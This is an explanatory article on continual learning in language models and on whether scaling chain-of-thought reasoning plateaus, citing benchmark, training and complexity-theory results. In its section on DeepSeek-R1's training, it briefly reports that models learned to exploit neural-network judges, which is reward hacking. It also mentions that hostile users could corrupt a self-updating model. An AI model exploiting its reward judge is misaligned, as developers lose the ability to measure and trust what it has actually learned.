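# Continual learning in large language models and whether chain-of-thought scaling plateaus

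## How language models reason and when they learn

Continual learning means improving from experience and keeping the improvement, as people do throughout their working lives. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, do most of their learning before release, and the numbers that store what they learned stay fixed afterwards. Models have still become much more capable since 2024, partly because developers trained them to write out long stretches of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers disagree about how far models can improve by reasoning for longer, and whether a system that does not keep learning could match the range of human ability.

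### Tokens, weights and the context window

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that are often a short word or part of a longer one. For every request, software first turns the text into integers, each of which points to an entry in the model's vocabulary (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The model then computes how probable each entry is as the next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

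Those probabilities depend on the weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network influences others. Weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token across a vast amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token a little more probable. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* points out that the model learns facts as a side effect. For example, it can better complete a sentence about the capital of France if its weights encode the answer.

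*Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the magazine Transformer, describes learning as, at its core, the updating of weights. By that standard, a model stops learning when it is deployed, because developers freeze its weights and a user's praise or corrections in a chat don't change them. The documentation for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a 2026 model, gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. Later information can reach the model only as text that a person or program supplies.

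That text sits in the context window, which is everything the model can take into account at one time, including what it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and gives its size as one million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, for Claude Fable 5.2 and the company's other recent models. Using more of the window costs more money, and accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens grows.

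Text in the context window can make a model better at a task without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. OpenAI demonstrated this with GPT-3 in 2020. A user could put a few questions with their answers in the prompt, and the model would answer the next question in the same way. The improvement lasts as long as the examples stay in the window.

To use the window, the model has to relate each token to the earlier ones, which it does through a calculation known as attention. In each layer of the network, every token gets three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The layer compares the newest token's query with the key of every token so far, turns the match scores into shares that add up to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

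output = Σ_j a_j v_j, where a_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d)

Here d is the length of the key. A later token never alters the keys and values of an earlier one, so the software stores them in a key-value (KV) cache instead of computing them again. An agent may call a model hundreds of times in one conversation, and Bolin explains that reusing the computation from earlier calls makes the cost of running the model grow linearly with the length of the conversation instead of quadratically. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input. The weights and the text completely determine the contents of the cache, so deleting it loses no information, though the software then has to spend time computing it again.

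### The chain of thought as working memory

The transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. It can therefore carry out only the same number of sequential steps before producing a token, whether the question is easy or hard. A chain of thought allows more steps because the model writes intermediate results into its context window, where later passes through the layers can use them. *Galactica* (2022), which introduced a language model for science, described this as using the model's output as an external working memory.

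*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models solve more problems when the prompt includes worked examples with the reasoning written out. Most of the arithmetic tests used eight such examples. One test problem asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after examples that gave only answers, but after examples with reasoning it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. The benefit appeared only at around 100 billion weights, and small models wrote fluent but illogical chains of reasoning.

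In experiments by Wei and colleagues, the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting depended on what the model wrote and on writing it before the answer. To test whether the extra tokens help simply by giving the model more computation, they had it print a row of dots before its answer, as many as there were characters in the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy stayed about where it had been without any reasoning. They also tested whether the reasoning helps by calling up relevant knowledge from pretraining, in which case it should help even after the answer. When the model gave its answer first and its reasoning second, accuracy again stayed at the baseline.

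The same effect has a mathematical explanation. Someone who keeps a running tally can easily tell whether a row of coin flips has an odd or even number of heads, however long the row. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proved that a transformer with a constant number of layers and constant numerical precision, if it answers at once, can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of constant depth. This class doesn't include the coin problem. With T steps of chain of thought, such a transformer can solve anything that a Boolean circuit of size T can. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) found that a chain adds little power if its length grows with the logarithm of the input's length, and more if it grows in proportion to the input's length.

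These theorems concern what a model could compute with some setting of its weights. They do not guarantee that training will find that setting or establish what the written steps do in a trained model. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that the tokens in these steps store intermediate values much as variables do in a program. The experiments tested one small model, with 1.5 billion weights, on two artificial tasks, chosen because intermediate results are hard to pick out in ordinary problems.

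### From a prompting trick to a trained ability

In 2022, users supplied examples of reasoning for the model to imitate. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, a model that produced long chains of thought without examples because it had been trained to do so by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest mathematics students in American high schools, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74 per cent with one attempt at each. OpenAI also reported that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and, separately, with more time spent on each problem. Its charts put computation on a logarithmic scale, on which each step to the right multiplies the amount of computation.

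OpenAI's announcement gave few details of the method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave many. Training began with a pretrained model and a stock of problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. A simple rule gave each attempt a reward r for a correct final answer, plus a reward for setting out the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The algorithm then scored each attempt against its group:

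A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all have the right format. Counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, with limits on how far one update can move the model. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every attempt equals the average and the problem contributes no signal, so the training relies on problems that the model solves some of the time.

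Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The reward does not depend on how the model reasons. Yet over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, the average score of DeepSeek's first such model on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its chains of thought grew steadily longer. The model began checking its work and trying other approaches, and at one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens late in the run, both accuracy and length jumped. The chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added written examples and further stages of training for the main R1 model.

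The need for checkable answers shaped what early reasoning models were good at. Developers trained them mainly on mathematics, code and logic puzzles, as IEEE Spectrum noted in 2025. DeepSeek decided against using a second neural network to judge answers to reasoning problems, because models learned to exploit such judges in large training runs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes the model's weights, so it is learning in the strict sense, but it takes place in the developer's data centre before release.

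### One task in a deployed agent

An agent is a model together with a harness, the software that gives the model tools and instructions and controls when it runs. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes what happens when a programmer types "fix the failing tests". The model cannot run the tests itself, so it writes a request, the harness runs them, and the output goes into the context window. The model reads the error messages, requests the relevant files, reasons about the cause, edits the code and has the tests run again. The loop continues until the model replies to the programmer without requesting another tool.

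Suppose the tests fail because the project keeps all its times in UTC but one new function assumes local time. The agent's first repair fails, but the second run of the tests exposes the mismatch, and the next repair works. The agent has learned something within the session, because its context window now holds a fact about the project that its weights do not contain. If another function has the same fault, the agent may well fix it on the first try. In a longer session the window might fill up, and the harness would then replace the conversation with a summary, which can drop details.

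When the programmer closes the session, the model's weights are unchanged. The next session starts with a fresh context window, so only written instructions and notes carry over. Claude Code loads the programmer's standing instructions and up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main file of notes the model saved for itself. Unless a note mentions UTC, the agent has to find that out again, whereas the programmer has come to know the project better without trying.

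Developers avoid updating a model's weights partly because training a network on something new tends to damage its existing abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Transformer adds that hostile users could easily corrupt a model that updated itself after every piece of feedback.

### Two questions and where they meet

The gains from longer reasoning may reach a ceiling, but what counts as a ceiling depends on what one holds fixed, such as the model or the way developers train it. In mid-2025, ARC Prize, which runs a series of reasoning tests, published *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. It described a new "narrative" in the industry that scaling up test-time compute, the computation a trained model uses while it works on a problem, would lead to general intelligence. ARC Prize did not believe this and called for new ideas.

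The other question is whether general intelligence requires continual learning. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that its absence was a major bottleneck that would take more than a few years to remove, and Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied that the problem might be easier than it looked. The researcher Nathan Lambert argued that continued scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". Amodei's reply suggests that continual learning could be necessary but easy to achieve, while Lambert's argument implies that it needs no separate solution.

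Much also depends on what general intelligence means. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides this into ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent, one of which is storing new long-term memories, which it describes as continual learning. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent overall and GPT-5, the leading OpenAI model of the time, scored 57 per cent, but both scored zero on that ability. This definition settles the second question in advance, since no system can reach 100 per cent without continual learning. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both this definition and that of Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis (a system that can do nearly any cognitive task humans can), arguing that human cognition is not truly general. It proposes measuring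 how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, which also makes learning central.

General intelligence here means the ability to do the range of cognitive work people can do, including work that a person has to learn on the job. This definition requires the results of learning but no particular mechanism, so a system could meet it by changing its weights, keeping good notes, or working everything out afresh each time.

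The last of these connects the two questions, since enough reasoning within a session might replace learning across sessions. In the UTC case it could, because the evidence is in the code and an agent that reasons quickly and cheaply may lose little by rediscovering it each session. But reasoning cannot recover what a client said on the phone if nobody recorded it, and a skill that takes a person months of practice may need more trial and error than one session allows.

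In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that long context windows could fill the gap. They called relying on them a "capability contortion", meaning the use of a strength to compensate for a weakness, and argued that it fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They did not run an experiment on tasks of that length. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its work by using its own notes. Its context window holds one million tokens, so summaries or notes have to carry forward the earlier parts of such a task.

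## What a ceiling on longer reasoning would mean

Someone who predicts that longer reasoning will plateau could mean any of four things:

- A fixed model stops gaining. With its weights held constant, it solves no more problems however many tokens it writes.
- The training stops paying. More reinforcement learning of the kind behind o1 and DeepSeek-R1 no longer produces models that reason better.
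- The cost becomes prohibitive. Accuracy keeps rising, but the next gain costs more than it is worth to anyone.
- Some problems stay out of reach. No chain of thought, however long, would let a transformer solve them.

One model might stop improving with longer reasoning at 20,000 tokens, while its successor, after more training, keeps improving up to 200,000. Cheaper chips can lift a limit set by cost, but not a mathematical one. An experiment on a single model can therefore show little more than that this model has stopped improving. A forecast about training needs separate evidence, such as how much more compute laboratories can add.

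### Flat scores and rising costs

On a chart like OpenAI's for o1, with computation C on a logarithmic scale, a straight line means

score = a + b log₁₀ C

so every further b points take a tenfold increase in computation. Suppose a model solves 40 per cent of a test's problems when it spends one cent on each, and gains 15 points with every tenfold increase. It reaches 55 per cent at ten cents, 70 at a dollar, 85 at ten dollars and 100 at a hundred dollars. The first 15 points cost nine cents a problem and the last 15 cost 90 dollars. This model never stopped gaining. Few people would pay the 90 dollars to check a piece of homework, but a bank with a fault in its payment system might not hesitate.

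Each new token also takes more computation as a chain grows, because attention compares it with all the earlier tokens, even with a cache. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by including a term in G(G + 1)/2 in its formula for the computation needed to generate G tokens. Doubling a long chain therefore roughly quadruples that part of the computation.

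The straight line has to end at 100 per cent, and on real tests the curve bends well before that. Educational testers often model the chance that someone of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty d as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit with each tenfold increase in computation. On a test whose problems all match its starting ability, it would score 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98 per cent. The last increase would add only three points, although ability would have risen by as much as before. On a test two units harder, the model would score 12, 27, 50, 73 and 88 per cent, and the last increase would add 15 points. Mistakes in a test's answer key can make scores level off even lower.

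Prucs and colleagues ran 19 open models on five benchmarks and found this kind of bend. Accuracy flattened below about 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per question on the easier tests, GSM8K and MATH-500, and at much larger budgets on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They concluded that extra reasoning cannot overcome a model's intrinsic limits. Their data support a weaker conclusion, because scores cannot exceed 100% and so would flatten earlier on easier tests anyway. Most of their data points also come from different models, each reasoning for as long as it normally would, so the curve does not show what any one model would gain by reasoning for longer.

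They also found that 97 per cent of the models used more computation on wrong answers than on right ones. A model would do this if the problems were beyond its abilities, but so would any model that writes more on hard problems and fails them more often. There would be better evidence of a real limit if one model's score levelled off well below 100 per cent, however long it reasoned, on problems that other systems solve.

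### One long chain or many attempts

A developer can spend test-time compute on one long chain of thought, in which later steps build on earlier ones, or on many separate attempts at the same problem. Researchers call these sequential and parallel scaling. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

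pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time has an 18 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts and about 87 per cent in a hundred.

The formula applies to one problem at a time. Suppose that on each attempt a model has a 50 per cent chance of solving any problem in one half of a test and no chance of solving any in the other half. Its average score is 25 per cent. Putting 0.25 into the formula would give almost 100 per cent for a hundred attempts, but the model would really solve about 50 per cent of the problems, because more attempts don't help where p is zero.

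Even when pass@k is high, the right answers still have to be separated from the wrong ones. In the example with p = 0.02, a hundred attempts contain on average two right answers and 98 wrong ones. For a formal proof, a proof-checking program can pick out the right ones. A checker that makes mistakes helps less than one might expect. If it accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, about two right answers and five wrong ones get through, and a user who picks one of these at random is right 29 per cent of the time.

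Without a checker, the software can take the most common answer across attempts. This works when the wrong answers vary. But if the model makes the same mistake in 10 per cent of its attempts and answers correctly in only 2 per cent, the mistake gets five times as many votes, and further attempts only make the wrong result more certain. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that on a task made of many dependent steps, majority voting brought only marginal gains, while longer chains of thought brought large ones.

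### How written steps add depth

One theoretical reason for that difference is that only a chain of thought lets the model take more sequential steps than the fixed number in a single pass through the network. A longer prompt gives the model more tokens to process in parallel but no more sequential steps, and extra one-pass attempts don't add any either.

In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey the problems that a transformer can't solve in a single pass. With constant numerical precision, these include everything outside AC⁰, such as the coin-flip problem. Theorists more often let the precision grow with the logarithm of the input's length n, which is enough to store a position or a count. This raises the limit to a larger class, TC⁰, which contains the problems that a circuit can solve with constant depth and polynomial size (no more gates than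 some fixed power of n) if its gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. Majority votes make counting possible, so the coin-flip problem becomes easy.

Counting cannot solve problems in which the order of steps matters. Suppose five cups stand in a row, labelled A to E, and are rearranged by a list of moves. Swapping the first two cups gives BACDE, and then moving the front cup to the back gives ACDEB. The same two moves in the opposite order give CBDEA. A person can follow a list of any length by keeping track of the row after each move, and a transformer can do the same by writing the row down each time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* proved that a chain whose length grows in proportion to the list is enough for this problem. Most theorists believe the problem lies outside TC⁰, which would mean that no transformer could solve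 it in a single pass for lists of every length.

A shortcut is to combine neighbouring moves into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on. A list of 128 moves then takes seven rounds instead of 128. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) described a transformer that handles a variant of the problem, with k permutations, in log₂ k + 1 layers. The number of layers this method needs grows slowly as the list gets longer, but a trained model has a fixed number of layers.

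He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on the problem, using the 60 rearrangements of five items that an even number of swaps can produce. Models that learned to write the running result after each move solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 moves. Replacing this chain with filler reduced accuracy to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about the same as the 1.7 per cent expected from guessing. Other models had to answer without a chain, although they saw the correct running result at every position during training. Accuracy collapsed at 16 moves with two layers and at 64 moves with four layers, while an eight-layer model still scored 89 per cent at 64 moves.

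*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* measured the power of chains of different lengths by comparing transformers with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The tape does not fit inside the transformer, so each token records the symbol the machine wrote in one step and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the past moves, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and reads what it wrote. Thus t steps of reasoning can reproduce t steps of any computation. Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce t steps of reasoning in roughly t² + n² steps. The table combines these results with later ones from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

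| Steps of reasoning for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Anything that takes a fixed amount of memory and one pass over the input, such as the cups |
| About n² | Also whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time |

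Chains of logarithmic length add so little because few of them exist. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) argues that the number of possible chains of that length is at most a fixed power of n, so a shallow circuit can check them all in parallel for a valid one that ends in "yes".

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that beyond n steps there is no length at which extra reasoning stops adding power. For any reasonable number of steps r(n) that is at least n, and any ε > 0, transformers with r(n)^(1+ε) steps can solve problems that transformers with r(n) steps cannot. Earlier theorems already implied that t⁹ steps are more powerful than t. To narrow the gap, Le and colleagues supposed that going from t to t^(1+ε) steps added nothing. A transformer could then pad its input with filler, apply that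 assumption to the longer input, and repeat this until t⁹ steps were no more powerful than t, contradicting the earlier theorems.

This rules out a universal plateau, but it does not show that any particular model will keep improving, since each new problem may need different weights. The absolute limits also don't appear to be specific to language models. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a transformer with an unbounded chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine. The only problems it cannot solve are those that no computer can, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop.

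Lower bounds on the number of steps bear more on how much computation reasoning requires. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) studied questions that apply one function repeatedly, such as who an employee's manager's manager is. It proved that a single transformer layer needs at least on the order of √(n / Hdp) reasoning steps, where n is the number of items the function covers, H the number of parallel attention calculations, d the length of the layer's lists of numbers and p their precision in bits. With H = 32, d = 4,096 and p = 16, the product Hdp is about two million, so the bound is negligible until n reaches many millions. The proof also covers only one layer, while real models have dozens. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2025 paper by Bavandpour and colleagues that derives lower bounds for a range of natural algorithmic problems.

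### What the theorems leave out

He and colleagues found a clear case in which training missed a solution known to exist. They tested another system of 60 moves, for which a shallow circuit is known, so a model could in principle always answer correctly without a chain of thought. On lists of 128 moves, their trained models answered correctly 25 per cent of the time.

The same gap appears when models do write chains. He and colleagues described the rearrangement problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object, and gave it to Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights. One line of reasoning per rotation would have been enough. With its full chain of thought, the model solved 62 per cent of lists with four rotations, 29 per cent with eight, and no more than 7.5 per cent at any longer length. The theory of transformers does not explain a failure at twelve rotations. The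 model has the depth it needs, but it either lacks a reliable procedure or does not follow one consistently.

The proofs also rely on idealised assumptions. The Turing machine construction assumes a simplified form of attention and a slightly altered network, and it lets the chain grow without limit, whereas a real context window has a fixed size. A number described as "polynomial" can also be enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible chains of ten tokens, which is far too many to check in practice even though the theory treats that number as a fixed power of the input's length.

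Some of the results rest on unproved conjectures. No one has shown that the five-cup problem lies outside TC⁰, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC⁰ might even contain every problem solvable in polynomial time. Such conjectures can turn out to be false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly computers must solve certain problems. Hundreds of studies relied on it, according to *Shock, vindication, regret*, an AFP interview in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Whether the five-cup problem lies outside TC⁰ is a separate question. With constant precision, no conjecture is needed because the problem is provably outside AC⁰.

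The theory clarifies when parallel attempts can replace a long chain. A hundred random guesses at the final order of the cups have an 81 per cent chance of including the right one of 60, so guessing alone can produce a high pass@100. But any quick way to check a bare answer would also solve the problem quickly, since one could run the check on all 60 candidates at once. A written chain is much easier to check. Each line follows from the line before and the next move, and He and colleagues point out that a one-pass checker can examine all the lines together, but if the chain skips the hard part, the checker has to do that part itself.

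### Whether errors compound

A different objection to long chains is that mistakes accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and every step has to be right, it completes t steps with probability p^t. In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun put this argument on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (autoregressive means writing one token after another, each based on the ones before). Setting p^t equal to a chosen success rate s gives the number of steps the model can manage:

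H = ln s / ln p

When s is 0.5, an even chance of finishing, a model with 99 per cent accuracy per step lasts 69 steps, one with 99.9 per cent lasts 693, and one with 99.99 per cent lasts 6,931. For a 90 per cent chance of finishing, the model with 99.9 per cent accuracy lasts only 105 steps.

The formula behind the pessimistic argument also supports an optimistic one, and Sinha and colleagues use it that way. When a model's accuracy on each step is already high, cutting its error rate to a tenth makes the longest task it can manage about ten times as long. On a test of single steps, the improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent accuracy would be a gain of less than one point, which a reader might take for a plateau.

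This calculation depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the model never corrects itself. If a model with 99 per cent accuracy instead notices and repairs nine of every ten errors, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and its horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. That repair rate is plausible for a programming agent that can run tests, but less so when nothing in the task exposes mistakes. The second assumption is that accuracy stays the same from step to step, whatever happened earlier.

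Sinha and colleagues tested the second assumption with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. When they had to answer immediately, all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even for Qwen3-32B, the best of the group, the chance of a faultless run fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

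The decline had two causes: the length of the conversation and the errors already in it. To separate them, the experimenters inserted a chosen share of wrong totals into the earlier turns and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. With no errors in the earlier turns, smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone did some harm, but models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell, even in the largest models.

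Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to pretraining, which rewards a model for continuing a text in the way it has been going, so after a string of mistakes, another mistake is a likely continuation. People usually get better at a task as they repeat it, but here having a record of its own work in the context window made the model worse.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models with their thinking mode switched on were as accurate at turn 100 after a record full of errors as after a clean one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task correctly instead of producing a likely continuation. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may help because the model then works out each turn afresh. Deleting old turns from the record also helped models without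 a thinking mode, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

They then gave models many words in a single turn and found the longest list each could add up with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion weights, could not handle more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, handled more than 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the simple formula held, GPT-5 would need about 99.99 per cent accuracy per step.

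These results refute the claim that compounding errors make long chains fail at some modest length. They are weaker evidence about long projects. A sum can be split up and computed in parallel, so it tests reliability more than depth, and each list has only one correct procedure. In real work, the number of steps depends on the plan, and some errors are easy to undo while others ruin everything after them. The experiment scored a run as failed after any mistake, so it could not measure how far self-correction would extend the horizon.

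## Experiments that make a fixed model think longer

On most problems, unlike adding up a list, a model has to choose its own steps. With more time, it might find a better approach, catch a mistake, or abandon a correct answer. Researchers have tested which of these happens by keeping a model's weights fixed and varying how much it reasons. Most of these experiments date from 2024 and 2025 and used models that newer ones have since surpassed.

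### The first gains

OpenAI's o1 scored higher on the AIME the longer it spent on each problem, and making several attempts in parallel raised its score further. It scored 74 per cent on the 2024 exams. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83 per cent, and using a trained scoring function to rank 1,000 answers raised it to 93 per cent. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

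In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, published a month before o1, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied how best to use a fixed amount of test-time compute. They tested Google's PaLM 2-S* on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They trained one version of the model to revise its answers, because models of the time were bad at correcting themselves, and a second network to score each step of a solution. They sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. The model did best on easy problems when it used all its compute for successive revisions, while harder problems needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. With the mix adjusted to the difficulty, 64 answers could do better than 256 independent ones.

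On problems that the model sometimes solved, extra test-time compute could let it beat a model about 14 times as large. On the hardest fifth, no method made much progress, and more pretraining was more effective. This limit on PaLM 2-S* did not apply to all language models. The following month, OpenAI reported that o1 solved 94.8 per cent of MATH problems, which must have included most of the hard ones.

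Snell and colleagues also found that extra computation could do harm in two ways. On easy problems, a more thorough search lowered accuracy, apparently because it found wrong solutions that the scoring network rated highly. The revision model turned about 38 per cent of its correct answers into wrong ones when it kept revising, so the software had to choose from the whole series of answers instead of taking the last.

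Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with eight open models of 7 to 235 billion weights and more than 30 billion tokens of output. No strategy was best in every case, but for each type of model, the best strategy's accuracy kept rising with the budget. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) found that simple set-ups stopped improving at a level that more elaborate ones exceeded. A plateau can therefore come from how a strategy uses the tokens, even when the model is capable of better results.

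Most of this research uses mathematics problems. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested nine models on eight tasks, which included planning calendars, reading mazes and finding the shortest route through a set of cities as well as mathematics. Models trained to reason did better on every task, but their advantage shrank as the problems got harder. Using more tokens did not reliably improve accuracy. For example, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within three points of each other on AIME 2025, but R1 used at least five times as many tokens.

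Balachandran and colleagues also gave each model five attempts and counted a problem as solved if any of them was right. By this measure GPT-4o, which had no training in long reasoning, came within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's average on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Guessing inflates scores under this measure, because GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options and five random guesses would include the right one 76 per cent of the time. The gap stayed large on AIME and the route-finding task, where guessing almost never works.

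### Stopping a model early and forcing it to go on

OpenAI did not explain how it varied o1's thinking time, but the method used for s1, an open model with 32 billion parameters from early 2025, is public. It is called budget forcing. If the chain of thought reaches a chosen length, the software ends it and makes the model answer. If the model starts to end its reasoning too soon, the software adds the word "Wait" and the model continues. s1's accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond rose with the average number of thinking tokens.

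*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that nearly all of the rise in this curve came from cutting chains short. Results were erratic beyond the length at which the model would have stopped on its own, with a fourth "Wait" raising the score and a fifth lowering it. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the successor, s1.1, learned from DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought instead of Gemini's and combined budget forcing with parallel methods such as majority voting.

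Accuracy almost always rises with length when chains of thought are cut short at different points. *Mid-Think* (2026) kept the first 10% to 90% of each chain, and accuracy rose steadily with the share kept. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) suggests why. It tested various prompts for brevity and found that each question had a sharp length threshold, and a model solved the question only if its chain was longer than that. If a problem's threshold is 3,000 tokens, raising the budget from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, or from 4,000 to 8,000, doesn't help. Averaging over many problems with different thresholds turns these jumps into a smooth curve that flattens once the budget exceeds most of the thresholds.

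A flat curve can also mean that the model has stopped using its full token budget. *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with increasingly large budgets on questions about objects, their positions and their uses. Both improved, but the curve flattened after about 2,000 tokens because Gemini did not reason for longer than that, whatever its budget. Raising the budget further therefore did not test the effect of longer reasoning in Gemini.

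In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) made open reasoning models keep working on 90 AIME problems after they had answered. They removed each final answer, added "Wait" or "Alternatively", let the model continue, and repeated this 40 times. Accuracy fell steadily for QwQ and the smallest version of DeepSeek-R1. For LIMO and the versions of R1 with 14 and 32 billion parameters, it rose over about the first ten rounds and then fluctuated. The models turned a wrong answer into a right one less than 10 per cent of the time. They mostly repeated themselves, and the two larger R1 versions kept their original wrong answer in at least 70 per cent of cases.

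This is good evidence that extra reasoning of this kind did not help these models. But "Wait" gives a model no new information, not even a hint about where the mistake is, and a person asked only "are you sure?" forty times might not do much better. The results also don't include the full-sized R1, which has 671 billion weights.

### Why wrong answers tend to be longer

Many reports of "overthinking" rest on the pattern that Prucs and colleagues saw, in which models use more computation on wrong answers than on right ones. Hard problems would produce this pattern even if longer reasoning always helped, because models reason longer on them and still get more of them wrong. Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens on each of 100 easy problems and solves 90, then uses 10,000 tokens on each of 100 hard ones and solves 30. Its long chains fail seven times as often as its short ones. But if it had to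 stop at 1,000 tokens on the hard problems, it might solve only five of them.

Comparing several attempts at the same question removes this effect. Zeng and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. The longest were about twice as long as the shortest, but accuracy hardly differed between them, and on the harder benchmarks it sometimes fell as length increased. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found larger differences. On mathematics benchmarks, the shortest attempt was on average 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points more accurate than a randomly chosen one. Across all its benchmarks, the longest was 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate than a random one.

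Even this comparison does not show that length causes errors. A model that makes a mistake may reach a contradiction, backtrack and try something else, which lengthens the chain. In that case, cutting the chain short would not correct the mistake.

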